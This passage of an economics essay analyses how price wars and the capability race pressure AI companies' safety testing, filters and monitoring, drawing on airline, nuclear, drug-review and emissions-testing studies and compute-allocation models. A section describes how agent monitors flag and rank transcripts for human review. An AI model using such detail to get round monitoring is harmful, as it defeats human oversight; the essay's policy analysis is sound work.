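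The link was strongest at small airlines, where the same rise in margin was associated with roughly 15 to 20 per cent fewer accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents were too rare to establish this difference firmly, but reports of less serious hazards from 1981 to 1986 showed the same pattern. Rose suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US safety regulator, may have enforced its standards more strictly at the largest airlines, or that those airlines may have found money more easily in a bad year.

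Rose's study of airlines supports one step in the argument about price wars, that a company short of money takes less care, whatever caused the shortage. The study is evidence about low profits rather than price competition, and Rose found no rise in accident risk after the US government deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978.

A later study by Madsen, which Brigham Young University described in a news release, examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. For every 10 per cent that results departed from the target, in either direction, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7 per cent. Perhaps managers who are about to narrowly miss a target have the most to gain from a small saving. If so, an AI company slightly behind its forecast may be more tempted to cut monitoring than one losing billions as planned.

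### Inspectors who compete by passing cars

A safety check can also drive customers away, even if it costs little to run. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Passing a car that should fail is illegal, but drivers want a pass, and the extra pollution mostly affects other people.

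Drivers leave a test facility that fails them, which gives the owner a direct reason to be lenient. Areas with many facilities may also have newer or cleaner cars, which could explain some of the difference in pass rates but not why drivers leave.

The researchers argue that competition has this effect especially where rules restrict price competition. A facility that can't attract drivers with a lower fee can attract them with an easier test. This differs from the price model, in which a company drops a filter to save money. The facility gives a lenient test to please customers, even though doing so saves it little or nothing.

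The closest equivalent in AI is a filter that refuses requests. Even a company with healthy margins could loosen its filter if refused customers can take the same request to a rival. Outside evaluators could come under similar pressure if AI companies chose and paid them, because a company could take its next model to an evaluator known to be lenient.

Competition can also make companies more careful. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarises a study in which companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Misconduct hurt a company's later performance in its market, but the effect was significant only if the company faced competition. Companies pay for part of the harm from injuries, because injured workers miss shifts and may claim compensation, whereas an emissions facility pays almost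 nothing for the pollution it lets through.

### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Starting in the late 1990s, about half of US nuclear reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at those that utilities kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected all reactors equally.

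Safety improved in Hausman's data. Fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure and unplanned power changes all fell at the reactors with new owners, relative to the others. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Other researchers found that electricity output at these reactors rose by 10 percentage points after the sales.

In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) explains the result by the cost of an outage. A reactor is cheap to run compared with the coal and gas plants it competes with, so it earned a large profit on each hour of operation in these markets. A hypothetical reactor that sells 1,000 megawatt-hours each hour at $40 each, and spends $15 to produce each one, would lose $18 million in profit during a 30-day shutdown, before any repairs. Maintenance that prevents the shutdown would be worth up to that much to the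 owner, even if nobody outside the plant was in danger. A regulated utility could pass its costs on to its customers, so it had less reason to avoid outages.

The owners of these reactors sold an interchangeable product, but price competition did not drive their margins to zero, because their rivals had much higher costs. The study therefore has little bearing on a host that sells an open-weight model at cost. It is more relevant to a company like Anthropic, which has a high compute margin and loses a lot of money when it can't serve its customers.

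Researchers disagree about whether the sales made reactors safer. Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai reanalysed the unplanned shutdowns in *Market Deregulation and Nuclear Safety* and, after correcting what they considered errors in data and method, found much smaller effects. When they excluded 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither side found that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

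Hausman also warns that the data can't measure the risk of a catastrophe. The explanation depends on a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. It may not hold for a plant about to close, because the owner has few future profits to protect. Limited liability further weakens the owner's incentive to run the plant safely.

Ramseyer argues in *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines* that Tokyo Electric built its Fukushima reactors as it did because it would never have to pay the full cost of a meltdown. An earthquake and tsunami destroyed the plant in 2011. The danger was foreseeable, since large earthquakes and tsunamis strike that coast every century. An owner can thus have good reason to prevent outages but much less reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company could pay.

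### Races to publish a protein's structure

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this field to study how racing affects quality. Researchers deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each one fits the experimental data. One measure is resolution, the finest detail the data can show, and researchers can't manipulate it.

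Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential from facts that scientists knew before starting, such as how many papers others had already written about the protein. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more likely to involve a race. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

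Hill and Stein tested whether quality falls with a protein's potential only because important proteins are harder to work on. They compared scientists who compete to publish with structural-genomics groups, government-funded scientists whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures. Being first matters less to these groups, because only about 20 per cent of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 per cent of other scientists' structures. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall just as steeply with potential in both groups, but it fell more steeply among the scientists competing to publish.

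In an experiment with similar results, Hill and Stein surveyed researchers in several fields and randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Those who believed they faced strong competition expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. These were stated expectations, but they match what structural biologists actually did.

Even a modest penalty for losing may make people hurry. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, although their work received less attention.

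Later researchers recovered most of the lost quality by determining the same structures again, usually with a new experiment. Giving the first teams more time would have cost less than these repairs, which Hill and Stein estimate at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, based on $120,000 for a typical structure.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed drugs to deadlines since 1992, when drug companies began paying fees towards the cost of reviews. It has to decide on nine out of ten applications within six months for priority drugs, and within ten months (originally twelve) for others. If the FDA misses its targets, it could lose money that pays its staff. Because the FDA has no competitor, its record can show how time pressure affects safety checks, but not how a race affects them.

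Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that 14 per cent of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. A severe problem meant withdrawal from the market or a new "black-box" warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers, and one of its officials objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

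Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 drugs and 5 per cent of 226. The gap remained after the correction, but it depends on only about two dozen drugs with severe problems.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) revisited the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. There was no such surge before deadlines were introduced. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.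 Both estimates are imprecise. Based on the standard errors, the odds could be 1.2 to 9 times as high for warnings and 1.5 to 32 times as high for withdrawals.

The researchers suspect that the final stage of the review suffers most. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff were concerned that they were rushing at the end of the process to finish drug labels, which carry the safety warnings. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers.

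Drugs that are difficult to review may take until the review deadline and also cause more problems later. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) offers some support for this. Among 222 treatments approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved near a deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others, while those reviewed in under 200 days had them at less than half the rate of the rest. The low rate after the fastest reviews is evidence against speed alone being dangerous, and probably reflects simpler drugs.

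Deadlines unrelated to the drug are a better test of whether time pressure affects safety. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) studied the surges in approvals before holidays and at the end of each month. December accounts for about a fifth of approvals, rather than the twelfth expected from an even spread, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). Drugs approved during the surges later caused more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The drugs' difficulty should not explain this, because difficult drugs are no more likely than easy ones to come up for decision just before Christmas, unless reviewers choose which reviews to finish by then.

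Nuclear licensing gives a similar result over a longer period. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review had fewer reportable safety events once running, after allowing for many other differences. The regulator may have used the extra time to find faults, or the owners of closely watched projects may have taken more care.

However, some time savings do no visible harm. The FDA's breakthrough therapy programme, begun in 2012, gives companies early advice from senior officials on promising drugs for serious conditions. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), a briefing from a US think tank, summarises a study which found that the programme cut late-stage development time by 23 per cent. The drugs were as safe after approval as similar drugs that went through the ordinary process. The FDA's advice let companies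 design more efficient trials. An AI company that tests a model during training instead of afterwards may also save time without doing harm.

### What decides the result

Four conditions help explain why pressure did harm in some of these industries and not in others.

| Case | Who bears the harm | Can anyone see the quality? | Does a regulator set a minimum? | Does a failure stop revenue? | Result under pressure |
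|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Passengers, crew and the airline | Crashes are visible, maintenance is not | Yes | Partly | More accidents after poor years, mainly at small airlines |
| Emissions tests | The public | Drivers see only a pass or a fail | Yes, but the inspectors themselves break the rules | No, and strictness loses customers | More lenient tests |
| Nuclear plants | The owner in an outage, the public in a disaster | Regulators can inspect | Yes, a strict one | Yes, at once | No measured decline in safety |
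| Protein structures | Later researchers | Yes, through standard scores | No | No | Faster work of lower quality |
| Drug reviews | Patients | Often only years later | The regulator is the one in a hurry | No, but missing deadlines endangers fees | More safety problems |

Letting anyone look up a structure's quality score was not enough to protect protein research, because the credit still goes to the first team to publish. A legal minimum was not enough for emissions tests either, because the inspectors depended on the people they were supposed to check. Nuclear plants did best. They are the only case in which a failure immediately cost the owner more than carelessness was likely to save, but they also had the strictest regulator, so these five cases can't show which condition mattered more.

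### How AI compares

In AI, safety measures often reduce revenue instead of protecting it. A reactor stops earning money when something goes wrong, but an AI service can keep running when its weapons filter fails, and a working filter interrupts paying customers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept selling its models and launched a new flagship less than two months later. Some failures do hurt sales directly, so a monitor that stops an agent from deleting its customer's files protects revenue, as reactor maintenance does. Work that mainly protects strangers is more like emissions testing, where the harm also falls on outsiders.

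AI safety is also harder to observe than airline safety, so customers of AI companies have less information about it. Airline crashes are public, and passengers, employees and insurers all have reason to watch an airline's record. Even so, Savage notes in a chapter on the industry that airlines rarely compete openly on safety.

Minimum standards for AI are weaker than those for reactors or aircraft, since AI companies' safety frameworks are mostly voluntary. The large airlines in Rose's study may have stayed safe in unprofitable years partly because the FAA required them to. Without such a regulator, even a large AI company might become less safe when profits fall, as the small airlines did.

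The comparison is weakest for rare disasters. Rose could count more than one accident per airline per year, and Carpenter could count withdrawn drugs, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

AI products also change much faster than aircraft. An aircraft design can fly for decades, so inspectors learn how it fails, whereas an AI company may replace a model within weeks. The cost of safety can change quickly too. Anthropic made its filters many times cheaper within about a year, while an airline can't expect similar savings on engine maintenance. Rose's estimate of how profits affect accidents therefore can't serve as a forecast for AI companies.

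The evidence on racing could understate the danger in AI or overstate it. Scientists cut corners when losing a race meant somewhat less attention and a slightly lower chance of publishing, while an AI company may believe its survival is at stake. However, such a company has far more staff and computers than a university laboratory, so it can run more tests at once. If it hosts its own model, it can correct some faults after release, as later biologists corrected poor structures. But it can't undo an attack that has happened or recall open weights other people have copied.

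## How the two pressures act on each other

A large AI company uses the same chips to answer customers, develop its next model and do safety research. Anthropic described its computing power to investors as "a single, fungible pool", a phrase the economist Li Gan quotes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Each hour of chip time can go to only one use. Price competition changes what an hour earns from customers, and the capability race changes what it is worth in research, so each pressure affects how much chip time is left for safety research.

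### One stock of chips

Anthropic also told investors that demand for computing had historically exceeded its capacity. Gan infers that the company sells less than its customers would buy because it wants to keep chips for research. If so, it values using a chip for research more than the revenue the chip would earn from customers. Low forecasts may explain part of the shortage, since Anthropic signs most of its computing contracts well in advance, but its managers still choose how to divide the chips they have.

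The division of computing between research and customers changes quickly. OpenAI put about three-quarters of its 2024 computing spending into research and development, according to an estimate that Gan cites. In 2025 it split its computing roughly evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Safety research gets a small part of Anthropic's AI research compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for one week, which relied on rough labels. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute doesn't measure the total effort put into it.

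Monitoring uses the same supply of computing as capability research and serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of a company's computing, with 64 per cent going to capability research, 19 per cent to serving customers and 4 per cent to running safety filters. In this example, the filters use a small share of the total but add about a fifth to the computing needed to serve customers.

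### Who should give up chips for safety

Gan asks whether extra chips for safety research should be taken from serving customers or from capability research. His model follows one laboratory through the same takeoff period as his race model. At the start, 50 per cent of the laboratory's chips are used for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. Gan again assumes that this split leads to catastrophe 75 per cent of the time, so the model can be used to compare choices but not to forecast the danger.

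Both capability research and service to customers have diminishing returns:

speed of research ∝ √(xK)

value to customers ∝ √(iK)

Here K is the stock of chips, x is the share of chips used for capability research and i is the share used to serve customers. Better models also raise both quantities. Halving the research share cuts the speed of research by 29 per cent, but because the stock of chips doubles every six months, this lengthens an 18-month takeoff by only about four months.

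A laboratory can move chips from customers to safety research without delaying the takeoff. Suppose a regulator lets customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value they would have received during the takeoff. Their share of chips can then fall from 45 to 35.2 per cent and the share for safety research can rise from 5 to 14.8 per cent, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. If the laboratory does most of the extra safety research early, the probability falls to 51 per cent, because early knowledge reduces the danger in every later month.

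Taking chips from capability research slows the laboratory down, which gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous level of ability but also keeps the laboratory at each level longer. Gan calculates that, on balance, a chip taken from capability research reduces the danger 25 per cent more than a chip taken from customers. But customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when the takeoff ends.

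The loss from that wait depends on how many of the freed chips customers can use. The table compares how much danger each of the two sources of chips removes per unit of value that customers lose.

| Share of chips customers can use after the takeoff | Danger removed if customers give up chips | Danger removed if capability research gives up chips | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
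| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Taking chips from customers is as good as taking them from capability research when customers can use 63.5 per cent of the chips, a share Gan calls the funding threshold. Above that share, only customers should give up chips, while below it capability research should give up some too. The threshold rises as customers give up more chips, because each further chip they give up is worth more to them.

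Taking chips from capability research causes less delay when research has a larger share of them. Taking one percentage point from a 50 per cent share delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months, compared with 0.09 months for a 65 per cent share. Once the research share passes 64 per cent, taking chips from research sacrifices less than taking them from customers, however many chips customers could use.

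### The 73 per cent outside paying customers

Anthropic may already be past that point. Gan calculates from the financial statements in the company's prospectus that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, or $2.4 billion of $8.945 billion. The remaining 73 per cent or more was spent on research, model development, staff use of the models and free users. In 2025, that share was at least 62 per cent.

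Gan concludes that Anthropic should free up extra chips for safety by slowing capability research, because its customers already get fewer than they want. The accounts support this only if free users and staff took less than about nine of the 73 percentage points, since otherwise the research share could be below 64 per cent. The conclusion also depends on how fast extra computing loses value for customers, which Gan had to assume. If it loses value more slowly than in his main case, Anthropic should take the chips from customers instead.

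A company with rivals faces different losses than Gan's regulator does. If it turns a customer away, it loses the sale, while the customer may lose very little by buying from a rival. If it takes chips from capability research, it may lose its lead. Price competition gives managers a reason to keep chips serving customers, and the race gives them a reason to keep chips in capability research. Neither gives them much reason to move chips into safety research unless that research also improves the product.

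### Whether a price war slows the race

A price war could slow the capability race by reducing profits from serving customers, which can pay for training. The invented company from the earlier examples had about $1.4 billion a quarter left for training, research and salaries before its price war, and $55 million afterwards. Without other funding, it would have to stop most of its research, and its testers would no longer be delaying a release that rivals were about to beat.

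But investors have paid for much of the race. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were more than two and a half times its revenue. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, according to Tully. At that rate, earning the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it had on hand would have taken more than sixteen years. Revenue has also kept growing through the price cuts. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Revenue and outside funding together let the two companies expand their computing capacity faster than the world's total supply grew, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

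A company with enough capital can keep developing more capable models during a long price war. This gives companies that can keep raising money an advantage over those that rely on their profits, and a better model is one of the best ways to persuade investors.

Long computing contracts make slowing down even harder. Tully counts $630 billion of them in Anthropic's prospectus and reports that the company can't cancel 70 per cent of them by value. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments would squeeze margins if demand slowed, since customers can leave at any time. If revenue fell, Anthropic's largest bill would barely change, so the company would have to save money elsewhere, perhaps by spending less on staff or outside testers.

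Losing customers would also leave the company with idle chips. Managers could give them to safety research at almost no cost, but they could just as easily give them to capability research. Even if no customer leaves, lower prices reduce the revenue the company gives up by moving chips to research. At $1 per million tokens, the invented company earns $1 from 50 cents of chip time. At 55 cents per million tokens, it earns only 55 cents from the same chip time.

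In 2026 investors were covering AI companies' losses, so a price war was more likely to add to the pressure on safety budgets than to give testers more time. If investors stopped covering those losses, companies would have to train fewer models. That would slow the race and give testers more time, even though safety teams would also have less money.

### Racing to escape a price war

In 2005 the economist Philippe Aghion and four colleagues described how competition can encourage innovation. When two evenly matched companies compete fiercely, both earn little, so each has a lot to gain from pulling ahead. The economists called this the escape-competition effect. A company far behind may instead innovate less, because catching up would only bring it into the fierce competition. In the economists' data on British companies, innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

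Before the price war, the invented company earns $500 million a month after the cost of serving customers. A new model that nobody can match would raise this to $700 million, so releasing it a month earlier, perhaps by shortening testing, would be worth $200 million. During the price war, the company earns only $50 million a month from its old model.

| Situation | Monthly profit with the new model | Gain from releasing a month earlier | Accident loss needed to justify a month of testing |
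|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price war | $700 million | $200 million | $22 billion |
| During it, if the new model keeps its full price | $700 million | $650 million | $67 billion |
| During it, if cheap models pull the new price down | $250 million | $200 million | $22 billion |

The last column uses the earlier assumptions that testing costs $20 million and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. If customers still pay the full price for the best model, the price war triples the accident loss needed to justify the test. If they pay only a fixed premium over the cheap models, the price war doesn't change that figure.

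Businesses' spending in 2026 suggests that a company can escape price competition by releasing a better model, but only temporarily. Roytburg reports that the average price paid to Anthropic jumped when Fable 5 came out, and the average price paid to OpenAI jumped after Sol launched, but both later fell. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, told her that businesses will pay high prices but compare them with the alternatives.

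A developer also has a theoretical reason to prefer competition on quality to competition on price. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) analyzes a market in which businesses build competing products on one developer's model. When these businesses compete harder on quality, the developer always earns more. When they compete harder on price, they buy less fine-tuning (extra training on their own data), which lowers the developer's profit if competition on quality is already strong. This result is about competition among a developer's customers, so it supports the escape motive only indirectly.

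Trying to escape a price war by offering the best model adds to the pressure on testing before release. It may relieve the pressure on monitoring, because a company with a premium product can easily afford a filter. Companies would have less reason to compete for the best model if most buyers found mid-range models good enough and stopped paying extra, or if companies found another way to escape the price war. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens, according to Roytburg. A company paid that way would lose money whenever its model failed at a task, so it would have more reason to test for reliability.

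### How long a lead is worth money

Open-weight models were already holding down the prices of closed ones before the price war of 2026. One example, from He and colleagues, is DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. Du finds that companies with closed models cut their prices after each major open release. The companies may have planned some of those cuts anyway.

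How long a company tests depends partly on how the open-weight developer caught up. Suppose the invented company's lead lasts one month instead of three. If the rival worked independently, a month of testing uses up the whole lead, so the company may test for only a few days or decide the model isn't worth training.

If the rival catches up by distillation (training a model on another model's answers), it can start only after the company releases its model, so the company loses very little by waiting. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect slower US development to slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil. It is uncertain how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. A US company that waits may also still lose its lead to another US company.

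A shorter lead is worth less, which should make companies less eager to race, but it may also lead them to release models more often. To stay ahead all year, a company needs four releases if each lead lasts three months, and twelve if each lasts one month. If each evaluation costs $20 million, that change raises its yearly testing costs from $80 million to $240 million and gives its testers less time between models. The closely spaced releases of autumn 2026 look more like companies speeding up than losing interest in the race.

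Open-weight models therefore probably add to both pressures for now, since they also reduce the profits from older models, which companies could spend on monitoring. If developers stopped publishing weights, or companies found a way to prevent distillation, leads would last longer and companies could release models less often. But each lead would be worth more, so competition to be first could become fiercer.

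### When cheaper models do the checking

Falling inference costs make monitoring cheaper too. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article on figures that Anthropic published, describes two monitoring systems for agents. The first checks actions before an agent carries them out. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that this system had blocked about one in 47,000. The second reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends the 50 or so most urgent to people.

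If each flagged transcript took a person an hour to read, reading all of them would take 2,500 full-time staff, while reading 50 would take slightly more than one. Cheap inference makes a first check by the model affordable at this scale. But people read only one flagged transcript in 2,000, so they depend on the model to rank the worst cases first.

Agents could use up the savings from cheaper monitoring by producing more text to check. R&D World cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that running a very large model will cost providers over 90 per cent less in 2030 than in 2025. Gartner also estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as ordinary chatbots. If the cost per token fell to a tenth, monitoring everything an agent produces on a task would cost between half and three times what it cost for a chatbot's task before the drop.

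The race can also cancel the savings from more efficient monitoring. When chips are scarce, a company that uses them for monitoring gives up other work they could have done. If a better monitor needs half as many chips, but each chip becomes twice as valuable in capability research, the company gives up as much value as before.

Cheaper inference is still the part of price competition that most relieves the pressure on monitoring. It also lets evaluators run more automated tests for the same money.

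### A frontier laboratory, a fast follower and a host

The balance between the two pressures depends on what a company does with its chips and who pays for them. Epoch AI compared Anthropic with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that follow the frontier and had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures are estimates based on press reports. Amounts are in millions of dollars except in the last row.

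| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Computing for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Research computing per dollar of revenue | $0.91 | $2.68 | $6.78 |

The capability race puts more pressure on a frontier laboratory such as Anthropic than price competition does. The laboratory spends most of its computing budget on things other than serving paying customers, and its margin on those customers easily covers the cost of monitoring. Price competition affects its safety work mainly by giving it another reason to hurry, since it can keep its prices up only by having a better model. This would change if its margin fell close to zero and investors stopped making up the difference.

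A fast follower is also under more pressure from the race than from prices, as long as investors support it. If MiniMax had halved its prices and sold the same amount, its revenue would have fallen by about $26 million, equal to 8 per cent of its $314 million of expenses. Falling prices still make a follower hurry, because it has to match an ability before other companies make it cheap. Evaluation is also harder for a follower to afford. The invented company's $20 million bill for testing a single model would have been more than a third of MiniMax's revenue for those nine months.

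If investors lose patience, a follower has to live on what its customers pay, and price competition becomes the stronger pressure. A follower that owns many chips can rent them out instead. SpaceX's AI laboratory probably had the least computing power of the five laboratories in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to a company filing that Willison (2026) quotes. The deal gives SpaceX an income that doesn't depend on winning the race, but it also gives a leading rival more chips.

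Price competition is the stronger pressure on a company that hosts open-weight models, because it sells the same product as its rivals at close to cost. It has no research chips to move into safety work, so it has to fund any extra checking from what its customers pay. Those customers can also run the models themselves. He et al. estimate that a business could run a 70-billion-parameter open model on eight chips for about $15,000 a month.

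When a developer publishes new weights, a host may hurry to offer the model because its rivals can do so the same day. But it gains little from being first, since the others soon catch up. To earn a lasting margin, it has to offer something besides the model, such as faster answers or better reliability. That margin could pay for a safety filter, but customers who came for speed would have no more reason than before to want one.

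## Which rules relieve which pressure

If price competition and the capability race affect different safety work, a rule that removes one pressure should leave the other in place. If a law makes every seller run a monitoring filter, the invented company no longer loses customers to a rival without one, but each month of testing still costs it $200 million. If every developer instead has to wait a month before release, the company can test without losing its lead, but a host that sells an open-weight model at cost still saves money by leaving out the filter. Some other measures, such as liability and mergers, affect both pressures.

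### Minimum standards for monitoring

A safety standard that binds every seller removes the careful company's price disadvantage, because its competitors bear the same cost and all of them can pass it on to customers. The standard can also cover harm to outsiders, which customers won't pay to prevent. A regulator would do better to require a result, such as blocking a set share of harmful requests in a test, than to require a level of spending. If a rule had required Anthropic to keep spending as much as its first filters cost, the company would have had little reason to develop its later, much cheaper filters.

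Tsoy examines two kinds of minimum standard in his model of an AI provider and the businesses that buy from it. One applies to the businesses' finished products. If this standard requires no more than the businesses already do, nothing changes. A stricter standard makes them do more, and the provider doesn't cut back in response. But profits fall, and businesses may stop using AI if the standard is too strict.

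The other standard applies to the provider's model, and businesses respond to it by doing less safety training of their own. Suppose the businesses want a safety level of 100 units and the provider supplies 30. If a regulator makes the provider supply 60, the businesses cut their contribution from 70 to 40, and the product is no safer. The total rises only when the regulator requires more than 100 from the provider.

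Such a rule can still save money, because the provider's training serves every business. The provider collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise joint profit when bargaining power is equal, the fee is a subscription, and ρ (the exponent for how well the provider's data suit each business) is 0.5. A moderate minimum therefore raises the industry's combined profit while lowering the provider's, but a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market.

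Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk. A minimum safety requirement for the provider would probably achieve more against that risk, because most businesses do no work on weapons filters and so have none to cut back.

The main objection to minimum standards is that buyers can avoid them. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model without a filter, and in Tsoy's model, businesses that do so generally end up with less safety training in total. He also assumes perfect enforcement, but a regulator would need access to a company's records to detect some cuts in monitoring.

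### Liability and subsidies

Fines for accidents work through the businesses' own calculations. In Tsoy's model, the level of safety they aim for is proportional to

(b/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where b is the cost of accidents at the starting level of safety, λ is the price of safety training, and β measures how fast accidents decline with training. If β is 1, doubling the cost of accidents raises the target by 41 per cent. Halving the price of training through a subsidy has the same effect. The fine lowers profits, while the subsidy takes public money.

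Whether the liability is new matters more than who pays it. If a law moves half of the businesses' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and neither safety nor anybody's profit changes. Liability for harm that nobody previously paid for increases safety if training can prevent the harm. If training can't, the liability mostly makes the business less profitable, which leaves less reason to invest in preventing other accidents.

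Liability also affects the race, because it raises the loss a company expects from an accident. The hypothetical company runs a month of tests only if an accident would cost it more than $22 billion, so making it pay for outsiders' losses could lead it to run them. But liability fails when the damage exceeds what the company is worth.

### Disclosure and buyers' requirements

With an audit, a thin profit margin can be enough to keep a seller honest. By Shapiro's formula, the invented company needed a margin of 5 cents per million tokens when buyers had a 5 per cent chance each year of discovering a missing filter. If an auditor checked every year and told buyers what it found, the company would need only a quarter of a cent. Even during the price war, its margin is 2.5 cents.

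That works only for safeguards that buyers care about. For the rest, a large customer could require the seller by contract to monitor traffic from all its customers. Anthropic depends on a few large customers for much of its revenue, so it would find such a demand hard to refuse. Monitoring only the large customer's own traffic would achieve little, because an attacker would use a different account. Few private buyers have reason to pay to protect strangers, so governments are the most likely to insist on this condition.

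Neither disclosure nor a contract of this kind makes a month's lead less valuable.

### A common limit on speed

More safety work does not by itself slow a race. In Gan's baseline scenario, requiring every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its computing on safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. If the laboratories also coordinate, with one rule setting the pace for all of them, the probability falls to 4.1 per cent. Coordination with the original 5 per cent safety share gives 5.8 per cent, so nearly all of the difference comes from speed.

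This comparison flatters coordination, because the coordinated laboratories almost stop capability research. Gan's other results include milder measures.

| Measure | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None, with three laboratories racing | 75% |
| One laboratory almost stops capability research | 57% |
| Every laboratory puts 25% of its computing into safety research | 53.6% |
| Two laboratories race instead of three | 53% |
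| A common limit that adds at most 12 months | 47% |
| A common limit with no cap on the delay | 6% |
| The same limit, with 25% of computing in safety research | 4.1% |

A shared delay of up to a year does only slightly better than the safety requirement. The requirement may also have a larger effect than it does in the model, because the model's racing laboratories speed up until they have no computing power left for customers. A real company needs revenue and would probably speed up less.

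All these figures rest on Gan's assumed 75 per cent risk at full speed.

If a limit slows every laboratory equally, none loses its place in the race. The limit needs inspectors, because a laboratory that secretly goes faster gains a lead over all the others. Foreign laboratories outside the rule could gain a lead openly, which is the usual objection to a national limit.

### One company's restraint

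When one of Gan's three laboratories cuts capability research from 50 per cent of its computing to almost nothing, its two rivals cut theirs only to 35 per cent. The resulting fall in risk is 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. If one laboratory alone cuts its research to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three do. This milder cut does only slightly better in proportion, achieving 30 per cent of the reduction from a common limit.

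In Gan's model, when three laboratories are nearly level and one holds back slightly, the others slow down only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each earns without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, they find that a company that credibly commits to a slower, safer course should lead its competitors to slow down too, and that all of them can gain. But it is difficult to make such a commitment credible, as Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause shows.

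### Why openness might slow a race

Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace, even without a limit, if each published its capability findings immediately. No laboratory could get ahead, so none would be rewarded for speed. Each laboratory's research would also advance all of them, so each would bear the full danger of its own contribution instead of a third of it.

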